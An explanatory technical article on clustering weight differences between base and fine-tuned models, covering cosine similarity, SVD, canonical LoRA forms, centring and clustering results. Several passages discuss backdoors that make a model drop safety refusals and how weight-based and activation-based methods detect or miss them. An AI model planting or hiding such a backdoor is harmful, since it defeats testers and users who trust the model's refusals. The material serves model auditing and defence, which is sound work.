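# Clustering weight differences between models to identify what a fine-tune added

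## What a weight difference is and what grouping it can show

Fine-tuning further trains a neural network that has already learned from a large, general body of data. It adapts the network to a task, a style or a set of rules by changing its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine how it turns an input into an output. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives the weight difference, or delta. Researchers group these differences, or pieces of them, to work out what fine-tuning added to a model and which parts of the network contain the addition.

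Usually, someone has a base model (the model the fine-tuning started from) and a descendant that somebody else fine-tuned, but not the training data. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) counted more than 3,000 fine-tunes of a single open model, Llama-2 7B, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2025, and they observe that developers who publish weights often withhold the data. Even a public dataset can be too large to read through, as Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*. The fine-tuning may have added skill at arithmetic, a habit of using emoji, or a backdoor, which is a secret phrase that makes the model drop its safety refusals. Ordinary testing rarely finds a backdoor, because a tester who does not know the phrase is unlikely to trigger the behaviour. But the fine-tuning that added it had to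 change some weights, and anyone with both models can compute that change exactly.

### The delta and where it sits in the network

If θ is the full list of a model's weights, the delta is Δθ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(base), computed entry by entry. A weight that moved from 0.50 to 0.53 contributes 0.03. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) named this difference a "task vector" in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*; other authors call it a "weight diff" or "fine-tuning delta". Adding Δθ to the base weights restores the fine-tuned model, so the delta contains every weight change from fine-tuning. But for a model with seven billion weights, the delta is seven billion unlabeled numbers, most of them small.

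A weight difference can first be divided up according to the network's layout. Most of the models studied are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (fragments of words, or patches of an image) and represents each token as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them. Within a layer, the attention heads carry information from one token to another, and the MLP block (for multilayer perceptron) then processes each token separately through a large set of units called neurons. A component is a layer, a head, an MLP block or a single neuron. In *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention*, Liao, Bao and Cao (2026) fine-tuned the last six layers of the image half of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. In the larger version they used, those six layers hold 96 attention heads.

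Most of the computation in heads and MLP blocks consists of multiplying vectors by weight matrices, and ΔW denotes the part of the delta that belongs to one matrix. Given the same input vector *a*, the fine-tuned matrix's output differs from the base matrix's by exactly ΔW·*a*. Zhong and Raghunathan start from this identity. A matrix's delta can be informative without any data because it determines how the matrix's output will change for every possible input. In the whole network, fine-tuning also changes the earlier layers, so *a* itself shifts and ΔW·*a* no longer accounts for the whole difference in output.

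Many fine-tunes store their change as a low-rank adaptation, a compact form that Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). Their method freezes the base weights and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the change, ΔW = BA. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, but a LoRA update of rank 8 stores only 65,536 numbers, because B has eight columns and A has eight rows. On GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, the method cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of 10,000. An analyst who receives a LoRA update can get ΔW by multiplying B and A, without subtracting the base weights. However, many different pairs of B and A give the same ΔW, so comparing the factors directly can mislead.

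### Cosine similarity, SVD and clustering

Cosine similarity measures whether two vectors point the same way, whatever their lengths. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths, and it runs from −1 (opposite) through 0 (at right angles) to 1 (same direction). For deltas with only two weights, the cosine of (3, 4) and (6, 8) is 1, because (6, 8) is the same change made twice as large. The cosine of (3, 4) and (4, −3) is 0. Straight-line distance can rank vectors differently, since (3, 4) is only 1.4 away from (4, 3), which points in a different direction, but 5 away from (6, 8).

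*Knowledge is a Region in Weight Space for Finetuned Language Models* (2023) reports that cosine similarity grouped fine-tuned models well, while straight-line distance gave no clear clusters, probably because weights grow during training for reasons unrelated to the data. Ilharco and colleagues found that the deltas of different image tasks are usually nearly perpendicular. The largest exceptions were similar tasks, such as two collections of digit images.

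Singular value decomposition (SVD) breaks a matrix into a sum of simple pieces, ordered by size. Each piece has an input direction *v*, an output direction *u* and a strength σ, called the singular value, so ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … . For example, if ΔW has rows (3, 0.8) and (4, −0.6), its larger piece has strength 5, input direction (1, 0) and output direction (0.6, 0.8), so each unit in the first position of the input moves the output five units along (0.6, 0.8). The smaller piece has strength 1. Dropping it leaves the rows (3, 0) and (4, 0), which keep 25/26, or about 96%, of the sum of the matrix's squared entries. In this literature, a "direction" is a vector of length one in the input or output space of a weight matrix, usually one of the singular vectors *u* or *v*.

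Clustering sorts items into groups whose members are more like each other, by some stated measure, than they are like outsiders. If the measure is cosine similarity and the deltas are (3, 4), (6, 8), (4, −3) and (8, −5), any sensible algorithm pairs the first two and the last two, because the cosine is above 0.99 within each pair and at most 0.09 across pairs. However, many algorithms need to know the number of groups in advance, and if the analyst asks for three, they will split one of the pairs. The number of groups is then an assumption. *Knowledge is a Region*, for example, based it on the number of datasets, which the experimenters knew, but someone with an unlabelled collection has no such number.

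### Three things to group

**Clustering whole deltas from many fine-tunes** can show which known fine-tune an unknown one resembles. The analyst needs the unknown delta and a library of others, all from the same base model, with some record of what each fine-tune was for. *Knowledge is a Region* describes repeated fine-tunes of the language model RoBERTa on a dozen text datasets. The clusters matched the datasets with 98% accuracy, but fine-tunes on the same dataset were close together only if they shared a starting point. In *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models*, Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2024) built a library of over 60,000 fine-tunes of an image generator, each adapted to a different person's appearance. This method can only place a model near something already in the library, and because it treats each delta as a single point, it cannot show where in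 the network the change is.

Dividing a single delta into parts requires only the two models. The analyst asks which components changed, or which weights moved together in one pattern. Zhong and Raghunathan apply SVD to two matrices in every layer, the ones through which the attention heads and the MLP block write their results, and keep the 20 strongest output directions of each. Liao and colleagues compare what the attention updates and the MLP updates contribute. Often no clustering algorithm is used, because the SVD or the architecture already supplies the division. The results are unlabeled, and finding out what a direction does takes further work.

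**Updates caused by single training examples.** A training example's gradient gives the direction in which to change the weights so that the model does better on that example. Examples that exercise the same skill tend to have similar gradients, so grouping gradients can show which examples teach the same thing. *Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) grouped the gradients of 5,000 instruction–response pairs used to fine-tune Gemma-3 4B, a small language model from Google. The tightest groups were short factual questions, grammar correction, yes/no classification and simple arithmetic. The groups reflected the kind of response, regardless of subject. This approach needs the training data, which a developer or an auditor with privileged access would have, but an outsider with only the two sets of weights would not.

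These loosely related techniques have no standard procedure or settled name. Searching for "weight clustering" mostly turns up work on compressing one model by replacing its many distinct weight values with a few shared ones. *Weight Clustering Reveals the Importance of Relative Rank in Large Language Models* (2026) is about this kind of compression. More closely related methods can also measure different things under similar names. *Analysis on distribution and clustering of weight* (2025) describes two statistical profiles of LoRA's A and B matrices. One was nearly the same for different models fine-tuned on the same dataset, while the other depended on the original model and not on the dataset. Grouping LoRA updates by the second profile would produce clear clusters, but they would reflect the original model rather than what the fine-tuning added.

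### Its place within model diffing

The wider field is model diffing, the study of what changed between two models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the search for differences in features or circuits, which are roughly the concepts a network represents internally and the sets of components that compute with them. Much of this work examines activations, the vectors that flow through a network as it processes an input. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026), for instance, learns a shared dictionary of directions from both models' activations. Other methods look only at outputs. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores the two models give to each possible next token, and *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) has a language model describe how the responses differ.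 Goel and colleagues start from the weights, but they train an add-on that lets the fine-tuned model explain in plain language what it was trained on.

The case for looking at weights directly is strongest when nobody knows which inputs to try. Zhong and Raghunathan looked for a planted backdoor in a model's activations using principal component analysis, a close relative of SVD. The method separated triggered from ordinary prompts when the sample included 313 triggered prompts but failed when it included 10, and a person searching for an unknown trigger has none. However, weights only show that a matrix would respond differently to some input, not whether such inputs ever occur.

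### Structure, match and cause

A group of weight changes can support three claims of increasing strength, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

The weakest claim is that the delta has structure, such as a few directions holding most of the change or the gradients of certain examples lining up. Clustering algorithms return groups even when the data have none, so even this claim needs a comparison with data that lack the structure. Rosser's procedure produced 500 patterns, and in 457 of them the gradients of the examples most strongly involved were barely aligned, with an average cosine below 0.1. Rosser regards most of the 500 as noise or overly broad mixtures.

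A stronger claim is that the structure matches a skill. Liao and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP to recognise 13 financial chart patterns, then compared the leading directions of each head's delta with a dictionary of text descriptions. In 41 of the 96 heads, at least one direction matched a financial term. When they repeated the training on the same images with generic captions, the number fell to zero, so the matches depended on the financial captions. However, the training captions shared vocabulary with the dictionary, which made matches easier to find. To address doubts about labels more generally, Goel and colleagues propose building fine-tunes whose added behaviour is known in advance and checking whether the method recovers it.

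Neither claim establishes that the structure causes the behaviour. Testing that requires changing the weights and measuring the effect, preferably alongside a random change of the same size. Ilharco and colleagues did this with a whole delta, which they obtained by fine-tuning GPT-2 Large on toxic comments. Subtracting it from the original model reduced the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%, while a random vector of equal magnitude left it at 4.8%. For parts of a delta, coherence is a poor guide to effect. Rosser's pattern for yes/no answers was among the most coherent, at 0.65, yet pushing the weights along it raised the share of such answers by at most 12 percentage points. A pattern for bulleted lists had a coherence of only 0.10, but pushing along it raised the share of responses with such lists from 33% to 94%.

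The chart experiment tested both whether the accuracy gain from fine-tuning depended on a set of weight updates and how much of the gain those updates could produce alone. Fine-tuning had raised CLIP's accuracy from 13.6% to 98.5%. When Liao and colleagues returned the attention value and output matrices to their base values and kept the rest of the delta (reversion), accuracy did not change, which on its own would suggest that those updates did nothing. But when they kept only the updates to those matrices and undid the others (retention), the model still reached 82.2%. The MLP updates alone recovered nearly all of the gain, so either set could produce most of it without the other. Barez and colleagues caution that, in any result of this kind, a component with a strong causal effect may be only a small part of the mechanism, and that knowing where a behaviour is located does not explain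 how the network computes it.

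## Preparing the differences so that they can be compared

Cosine similarity can be computed between any two lists of numbers of the same length, even if their entries refer to unrelated weights. Before clustering weight differences, an analyst therefore has to make sure that entries in the same position refer to corresponding weights. The analyst also has to choose a similarity measure, put LoRA updates into a form that depends only on the update itself, and decide which parts of each difference to keep.

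### A shared base and matching tensors

Swapping two neurons in an MLP block, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, rearranges the numbers in the block's matrices but does not change its output for any input. Suppose base Q is a copy of base P with two neurons swapped, and fine-tuning on arithmetic strengthens the same neuron by 0.3 in both. The delta is (0.3, 0) in P and (0, 0.3) in Q, so the cosine between the deltas is 0 even though both models learned the same thing in the same way. *Extracting information from fine-tuned weights* states the general principle that two sets of weights defining the same function should count as one.

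Fine-tunes of a single base largely avoid the problem of mismatched neuron order, because they all start with their neurons in the same order. Putterman, Lim and colleagues (2024) note in *Learning on LoRAs* that reordering badly hurts attempts to average models trained from scratch, whereas simple methods merge fine-tuned models well. Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues (2026) likewise say in *Adapters as Data* that the shared base makes it meaningful to compare adapters, which are LoRA updates stored as separate files. They drew on Dravid and colleagues' collection of face adapters, and they point out that its 64,974 adapters cover only 9,256 distinct faces. Clustering that collection without first removing near-duplicates could produce thousands of tight groups that were only repeated runs.

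Shared adapters often come with incomplete descriptions, so the base model needs to be checked carefully. Tensors (arrays of weights, such as a single matrix) must have the same names and shapes, but so do those of two models trained from scratch on the same architecture. For a full set of weights, the size of the difference is a better guide. Fine-tuning usually changes a matrix by a small fraction of its length. Two unrelated matrices of similar length are nearly perpendicular, so their difference is about 1.4 times as long as either.

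The mistake of subtracting the wrong base model is harder to notice when that model is closely related to the true base. If several developers fine-tuned the chat version of a model and the analyst subtracts the original version, every delta also includes the weight changes from chat training. Those changes are identical in every delta, so they make all the deltas look alike, whatever their tasks.

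If a collection spans several base models, the analyst can try to align them first. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) searches, without using any data, for a reordering of one model's units that matches another's. It keeps attention heads separate, because a careless reordering can assemble one head from rows that belonged to several. *Cross-Model Transfer of Task Vectors via Few-Shot Orthogonal Alignment* (2025) instead uses rotations, which preserve a delta's length and rank, but it needs some labelled examples. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (Son, Jung and colleagues, 2026) fits separate rotations for the input and output sides, using one pass over a small calibration set, and can connect models of different width and depth. All three papers judged an alignment by whether a skill still worked after its transfer to the new base.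 Success on that test does not guarantee that the transfer preserves the similarities among many deltas, which clustering requires.

Base models that are very similar may need no alignment. Han, Neri and colleagues (*W2T*, 2026) trained a classifier to predict facial attributes from LoRA updates to Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image generator, and then applied it unchanged to updates to version 1.5. They measured AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 50% for guessing. The classifier reached 89.2%, compared with 89.3% for one trained on version 1.5 updates.

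### Direction and length

Longer training usually produces a larger delta, so Euclidean (straight-line) distance mixes what a model learned with how long it trained. For example, suppose a short run on maths has delta (1, 0), a long run on maths has delta (4, 0.4) and a short run on law has delta (0, 1). The short maths run is 1.41 from the law run but 3.03 from the long maths run, so Euclidean distance groups the two short runs despite their different subjects. Cosine similarity groups the two maths runs, which score 0.995, while the two short runs score 0. Cosine similarity also worked better than Euclidean distance in the study of RoBERTa fine-tunes.

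Cosine similarity ignores the length of a weight difference, which sometimes matters. The differences for a barely trained model and a fully trained one can have a cosine near 1 even if only the second model has acquired the skill. Length also reflects how the model was trained. Putterman and colleagues describe an attack by Salama and others (2024) that uses the singular values of a LoRA update to estimate how many examples the developer trained on. An analyst who clusters by cosine can record the lengths separately and then check whether they differ between clusters.

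Neither measure captures behaviour. *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?* (2026) stresses that people compute deltas in weight space but judge models by what they do, and that closeness in one need not mean closeness in the other. Some evidence suggests that the two are related. In *Towards Modular LLMs by Building and Reusing a Library of LoRAs*, Ostapenko, Su and colleagues (2024) sampled pairs of tasks and trained one LoRA update on each task and another on both together. For GPT-Neo and Phi-2, tasks tended to gain more from joint training when their separate updates had higher cosine similarity, though any single pair can depart from this trend.

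### Removing the ambiguity in LoRA factors

LoRA stores a rank-r update as a pair of matrices (B, A) that are multiplied together. For any invertible r × r matrix G, the pair (BG, G⁻¹A) gives the same update, because (BG)(G⁻¹A) = BA. The model behaves identically, but all the stored numbers may differ.

Even at rank one, comparing flattened factors by cosine can make an opposite update look closer to the original than an identical one. Let B be the column (2, 0) and A the row (1, 0). Their product is a matrix with 2 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. The pair B = (−1, 0), A = (−2, 0) gives the same matrix. Flattened into single vectors, the two pairs become (2, 0, 1, 0) and (−1, 0, −2, 0), and their cosine is −0.8. Changing only the sign of the original B reverses the update, but the flattened pair is then (−2, 0, 1, 0), whose cosine with the original is −0.6.

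Flattened factors can still produce useful groups if one team trains every adapter the same way. Ostapenko and colleagues flattened the factors of 256 LoRA updates, each for a different language task, and sorted the tasks into ten groups by cosine similarity. They then trained one new adapter per group. With the average of those ten adapters, Phi-2 reached 67.1% accuracy on ten unseen tasks, a small improvement over the 66.4% it reached with random groups. Adapters from a public site, with different ranks and training software, would be harder to group.

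Putterman and colleagues compared several ways of presenting a LoRA update to a classifier. Han and colleagues use the form in the last row of the table.

| Representation | Same for every factor pair? | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| B and A, flattened | No | Identical updates can look different |
| B and A, rotated to match a template pair | Only if the pairs differ by a rotation or reflection | Scaling B up and A down still changes the result |
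| Singular values of BA | Yes | Drops all directions, so an update and its reverse look alike |
| BA, multiplied out | Yes | Far more numbers to store and compare |
| Singular values and directions of BA | Yes, once a rule fixes the signs | Directions with equal singular values remain interchangeable |

Computing the singular values and directions does not require multiplying out BA. Han and colleagues use QR decomposition, which splits a tall matrix into a matrix Q, whose columns are perpendicular and have length one, and a small triangular matrix R:

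1. Decompose B into Q_B R_B, and the transpose of A into Q_A R_A.
2. Multiply the small matrices to get the core, M = R_B R_Aᵀ, which has only r rows and r columns. The update is now ΔW = Q_B M Q_Aᵀ.
3. Apply SVD to the core, so that M = Û Σ V̂ᵀ.
4. Convert the directions back to full size with U = Q_B Û and V = Q_A V̂. Then ΔW = U Σ Vᵀ is the SVD of the whole update.
5. Fix the signs, for example by making the largest entry of each output direction positive and flipping the matching input direction whenever the output direction flips.

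In the rank-one example, the first pair gives a singular value of 2, with both directions equal to (1, 0). The second pair also gives 2, but its directions may both be (−1, 0), which multiply to the same matrix. The last step changes both to (1, 0). In Han and colleagues' timings, this method took 0.8 milliseconds, compared with 73 milliseconds for applying SVD to the multiplied-out update.

An analyst who wants only the cosine between two updates can skip the decomposition. The inner product of two matrices, meaning the sum of the products of their matching entries, is

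⟨ΔW₁, ΔW₂⟩ = tr((B₁ᵀB₂)(A₂A₁ᵀ)),

where tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries. Both brackets are small: at rank 8, each has eight rows and eight columns. Dividing by the square root of ⟨ΔW₁, ΔW₁⟩ × ⟨ΔW₂, ΔW₂⟩ gives the cosine. For the two equivalent rank-one pairs, the brackets are −2 and −2, so the inner product is 4. Each update's product with itself is also 4, and the cosine is 1, as it should be. For a whole model, the analyst adds up the inner products over all the matrices before dividing.

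The formula also works for updates of different ranks. Flattened factors can't be compared in that case because the vectors have different numbers of entries. LoRA software usually multiplies BA by a constant from its settings file. A single constant for the whole adapter doesn't affect the cosine, but it must be included when comparing the norms of updates.

### What the canonical form gained in W2T

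W2T turns each singular value, with its output and input directions, into a token. A small transformer then combines the tokens from all the adapted matrices into one vector per LoRA update. To test W2T, Han and colleagues trained 10,177 updates for Stable Diffusion 1.4, each on 21 images of one celebrity's face, and another 11,788, each on one picture of a bird. For the language model Llama-3.2-3B, they trained 20,000 updates, each on one text from GoEmotions, a dataset with emotion labels, and 10,000 on the school science questions of ARC-Easy with varied training settings.

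The experiment closest to clustering used another pool of 1,296 updates for Llama-3.2-3B, each trained on one of four tasks: harder science questions (ARC-Challenge), yes/no questions (BoolQ), school maths (GSM8K) or short programs (MBPP). For each of 600 query updates, trained on between 1 and 256 examples, each method ranked the pool, with the aim of placing updates from the same task first. Rankings were scored by NDCG@10, which looks at the first ten places, gives more weight to higher ones and has a maximum of 100. Each task makes up about a quarter of the pool, so a random ranking would score around 25. Ranking by cosine similarity between the raw LoRA weights scored 35.7 on average, and W2T scored 65.7.

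W2T scored 99.1 on ARC-Challenge but 25.0 on GSM8K, which is no better than chance and below the 33.4 of raw cosine. The difference in averages also reflects training as well as the canonical form, since Han and colleagues had trained W2T to predict the accuracy of ARC-Easy updates, whereas ranking by raw cosine needs no training. They did not test an untrained cosine between canonical updates, which an analyst without labels would most likely use. They made a cleaner comparison by feeding W2T raw factors in place of the canonical form, and its performance on the face attributes fell to about the level of the encoders designed for raw factors.

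Predicting which emotions a GoEmotions update had learned from was much harder. W2T reached an AUROC of 61%, compared with 90% for the face attributes, although none of the other four encoders exceeded 52%. A single short text may leave little trace in the update. In the retrieval experiment, scores rose from 42.8 for queries trained on one example to 72.0 for those trained on 256. But the amount of data cannot be the whole explanation, because the bird updates also came from one example each and their AUROC was 74%.

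### The random seed

The canonical form describes ΔW exactly, including any part due to chance. LoRA training typically starts with B at zero and A filled with random numbers set by a seed. Ban and Ji (2025), in *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs*, fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B on classification and on summarisation, with the same seed or different ones. They compared the spaces that the matrices span, which do not depend on G. With the same seed, the A matrices were highly similar even though the tasks differed. With different seeds, the A matrices had little in common even for the same task, while the B matrices were more alike. During training, A hardly changed direction, and B accounted for most of the change.

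The rows of a LoRA adapter's A matrix determine which input directions the update responds to. Two random vectors with 4,096 entries typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value. If two adapters start from different seeds and their A matrices stay near their starting points, A₂A₁ᵀ is therefore close to zero, and so is the inner product of the two updates, however similar the B matrices are. Two maths adapters can then have a cosine near 0 while adapters that share a seed have noticeably higher ones, so clustering may group adapters by seed rather than by task.

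Comparing only the output directions avoids much of this difficulty. Wu and Pan (2026) do this in *GRAM* to choose which fine-tunes to merge into one model. For each matrix, they take the output directions U of two rank-r updates and find the principal angles between the two spaces that these directions span. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one space and any in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between directions perpendicular to those already found. The squared distance is the sum of the squared sines of these angles, which equals r − ‖U₁ᵀU₂‖², where ‖ ‖² means the sum of squared entries. If two rank-2 updates share one output direction and are otherwise perpendicular, the angles are 0° and 90° and the squared distance is 1, out of a maximum of 2. Wu and Pan average the squared distance over the layers and pass the result to k-means, a standard clustering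 algorithm.

They leave out the input directions for a different reason. When several updates must share one set of output directions, the error depends only on each update's output directions and singular values. They also drop the singular values, to separate direction from size. Strong and weak directions therefore count equally, and an update and its exact reverse have a distance of 0 because both write to the same output directions.

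### What to keep from each delta

Most of what a model learns in fine-tuning appears to be in its linear layers, the weight matrices of the attention heads and MLP blocks. *Whoever Started the Interference Should End It* (2025) reports that a model with only the linear-layer part of its delta performs about as well as the full fine-tuned model. Dropping the remaining tensors, such as the scaling factors in normalisation layers, should therefore lose little of the information needed to identify the main skill.

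Joining all the entries of those matrices into one vector loses no further information, but the layers that changed most then dominate the cosine. Suppose two models both changed by (10, 0) in their first layer, while in the second layer one changed by (1, 0) and the other by (0, 1). The overall cosine is 0.99. If the analyst first scales each layer's delta to length one, the cosine becomes 0.5, the average of 1 for the first layer and 0 for the second. This scaling discards information about which layers changed most. It helps if the second layer contains the skill and the first only a shared change of style, but it can also magnify a layer whose small changes are noise.

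Deltas can also be masked, which means keeping only the largest changes and setting the rest to zero. *TIES-Merging* (2023) does this before merging, and it handles the sign of each change separately from its size. Masking suits changes confined to a few weights. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites work that found such sparse deltas in models trained by reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards. Masking suits low-rank changes less well. If a rank-one update to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has strength σ and spreads evenly over all inputs and outputs, each entry changes by only σ/4,096. A mask could delete the whole update and keep a few large, unrelated entries.

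Keeping the strongest singular directions preserves such patterns. *Model Merging* (2026) describes a compression method that, for a set of T tasks, keeps 1/T of each layer's directions and retains 99% of the accuracy. That accuracy is measured on the task each model was trained for, so compression could remove a backdoor that depends on a weak direction without lowering the score. Wu and Pan also found that the number of directions an update needs varies sharply between tasks and layers, so a fixed cut-off removes more from some updates than from others.

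The last choice is whether to subtract the collection's average delta from every member, which is called centring. Suppose two maths fine-tunes have deltas (5, 1) and (5, 1.2), and two law fine-tunes have (5, −1) and (5, −1.2). The 5 might come from a chat format that all four learned. Every pair has a cosine of at least 0.89, so the collection looks like a single group. The average is (5, 0), and after centring, the cosine is 1 between fine-tunes on the same subject and −1 between fine-tunes on different subjects. Centring also removes the error if the analyst subtracted the same wrong base from every model.

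*Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how much of a collection of deltas is shared. After scaling the deltas, it splits the average squared change at each weight into the square of the average change and the variance around that average. The first part's share of the total, called the coherence ratio, runs from 0 to 1. In the maths and law example, without scaling, the ratio is 1 for the first weight and 0 for the second. Some collections have little shared change to remove. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* found that the deltas of models specialised by reinforcement learning within one benchmark were already nearly perpendicular.

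Centring removes whatever the fine-tunes have in common, even if that is the skill the analyst is looking for, and the result depends on which other fine-tunes are in the collection. With only two deltas, the cosine is always −1, because they lie at equal distances on opposite sides of their average. In an unbalanced collection, centring shrinks the deltas of the majority. If nine maths fine-tunes have delta (1, 0) and one law fine-tune has (0, 1), the average is (0.9, 0.1). Subtracting it reduces each maths delta to (0.1, −0.1), about a seventh of its former length, so noise in the maths deltas affects their cosines far more.

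## Grouping many fine-tunes to place an unknown one

If similar training produces similar deltas, we can estimate what an unknown fine-tune learned by finding the known fine-tunes with the closest deltas. Researchers have tried grouping deltas this way for language models, image generators and robot controllers, with results ranging from nearly perfect to no better than chance.

### From a library to a label

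1. Compute the delta of every model in the library.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between every pair of deltas.
3. Cluster the library without using the labels, then check whether the clusters match them.
4. Compute the cosine between the unknown delta and each library member, and take the most common label among the closest few.

The clustering in step 3 only checks whether differences in training are visible in this library's weights. That check matters because step 4 always returns an answer, even if the library contains nothing like the unknown model. The analyst should therefore also compare the best match's cosine with those typical in the library. For example, if fine-tunes typically have a cosine of 0.4 when they share a dataset and 0.05 when they don't, a best match of 0.38 suggests similar training, while 0.06 suggests that the unknown model belongs to none of the known groups.

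The choice of clustering algorithm depends mostly on the size of the library and whether the analyst knows how many groups to expect. K-means starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each delta to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. It suits large libraries because it doesn't compare every pair of deltas; the collection of 64,974 face adapters has about 2.1 billion pairs. K-means uses straight-line distance, so the analyst should first scale every delta to length one. The squared distance between two deltas is then 2 − 2 × their cosine similarity, so distance and cosine similarity rank pairs from most to least similar in the same order.

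Spectral clustering needs only the table of pairwise similarities. It treats the models as points in a network, with stronger links between more similar models, and uses eigenvectors of a matrix built from those links to give each model a few coordinates. Strongly linked models end up close together, and k-means usually then groups them. This suits a few hundred models with many millions of weights each, because the algorithm never handles the long weight vectors. It can also find groups with irregular shapes, which k-means alone tends to split.

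Unlike those two methods, hierarchical clustering does not need the number of groups in advance. It starts with each model in its own group and repeatedly merges the two most similar groups, which produces a tree. The analyst can cut the tree at any level, for example to group models by dataset or by broader family of tasks. However, the method never undoes a merge, so an early mistake affects every group above it in the tree.

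### Scoring a grouping

The simplest score is accuracy: match each cluster to one label and count the share of models in the right cluster. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) looks at pairs of models instead. It asks how many pairs both the clustering and the labels put together, and corrects for the number expected by chance:

ARI = (S − E) / (M − E)

S is the number of pairs that are together in both the clustering and the labels, and E is the number expected if the clusters kept their sizes but had random members. M is the average of the number of pairs together in the clustering and the number together under the labels. A perfect match scores 1 and a random grouping scores about 0.

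For example, suppose three of six models learned maths and three learned law, and an algorithm groups one maths model with the law models. Of the 15 pairs of models, 6 are together in the labels, 7 are together in the clustering, and 4 are together in both. So E = 6 × 7 / 15 = 2.8, M = (6 + 7) / 2 = 6.5, and the ARI is (4 − 2.8) / (6.5 − 2.8) = 0.32, although the accuracy is 83%. The correction for chance matters most when there are many groups. With 140 equal groups, a random clustering would agree with the labels on about 98.6% of pairs, because almost every pair is apart in both.

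The silhouette score measures how well separated the groups are. For each model, let *a* be its average distance to the other members of its own group, and *b* its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. Its silhouette is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

and the score for a collection is the average over all models. It runs from −1 to 1, and a high score requires each model to be much closer to its own group than to any other. An analyst can calculate it for the clusters an algorithm finds, or for the known labels without running any clustering algorithm.

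### RoBERTa fine-tunes grouped by dataset

The best-known result for whole deltas comes from *Knowledge is a Region in Weight Space for Finetuned Language Models*, by Gueta and others (2023). They fine-tuned all of RoBERTa-base's roughly 120 million weights on classification datasets, such as one for judging whether a sentence is grammatical. They trained on each dataset 20 times, changing only the order of the examples and the starting values of the output layer. Spectral clustering on cosine similarity, with 12 clusters for the 12 datasets, grouped the models by dataset with 98% accuracy. Nine of the clusters matched a dataset perfectly.

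The paper reports 280 models, but 20 runs on each of 12 datasets makes 240, and the 13 datasets its appendix lists in this group would make 260. The cluster plot also includes CoPA, a small dataset that the main text lists as excluded. The discrepancy hardly affects the result, since 98% accuracy means about five misplaced models whichever total is right, but it is unclear exactly which models were clustered.

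Recognising repeated runs on identical examples is easier than placing an unknown model, which will seldom have the same training data as anything in the library. Gueta and others ran a harder test with three families of datasets: topic classification, sentiment (whether a text is positive or negative) and natural language inference (whether one sentence follows from another). They trained on each dataset five times and grouped the resulting models into three clusters. The clusters matched the families with 90% accuracy, even though the datasets within a family contain different texts. The inference family separated perfectly, while topic and sentiment had F1 scores of 87 and 83. F1, which has a maximum of 100, combines the share of a cluster that belongs to the family with the share of the family that falls in the cluster.

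Adding a fourth family, datasets of Twitter posts, worked badly. The Twitter group scored only 30, and the topic score fell to 61. The Twitter datasets share a source of text but not a task, and one of them, on tweet sentiment, belongs to two families, which an algorithm that puts each model in exactly one group cannot represent. The result suggests that the task influenced these deltas more than the source of the text did, although a single set of Twitter datasets is weak evidence.

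The clusters depended little on the amount of training data. Gueta and others took nine of the datasets and fine-tuned models on samples of 200, 400, 800, 1,600 and 3,000 examples from each. The models still clustered by dataset in all but one case. They did not group by sample size even when the number of clusters was set to the number of sample sizes. A small sample was enough to set the direction of the delta. The choice of base model mattered much more, as fine-tunes of two separately trained versions of RoBERTa grouped by version.

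Placing a model is useful only if its position is related to its abilities. *Knowledge is a Region* tested this by freezing each model's main weights, training a new output layer for the task being tested, and comparing the losses. On MNLI, a large inference dataset, every model fine-tuned on MNLI beat every model fine-tuned on something else, and so did every model made by averaging the weights of several MNLI fine-tunes. Membership in a broader family predicted performance less reliably. On inference tasks, models from the inference family beat models from outside it in 75.3% of comparisons, though averages of family members won every comparison.

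### A contrary result with LoRA adapters

Xu, Sethi and colleagues (2025), in *Delta Activations*, found almost no grouping in the weights of LoRA fine-tunes. They trained 15 rank-8 adapters for each of three base models (LLaMA-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B), with three adapters for each of five domains (law, maths, medicine, common sense and programming). Each domain's three adapters were trained on non-overlapping sets of 3,000 examples from the same dataset. They then measured how well four ways of representing a fine-tune separated the known domains.

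| Representation | LLaMA | Gemma | Qwen | Average silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA weights, flattened | −0.035 | −0.060 | −0.034 | −0.043 |
| Mask marking the 1% of weights that changed most | 0.133 | 0.208 | 0.229 | 0.190 |
| Numerical summary of the model's written answers | 0.221 | −0.053 | 0.096 | 0.087 |
| Difference in activations | 0.645 | 0.545 | 0.653 | 0.614 |

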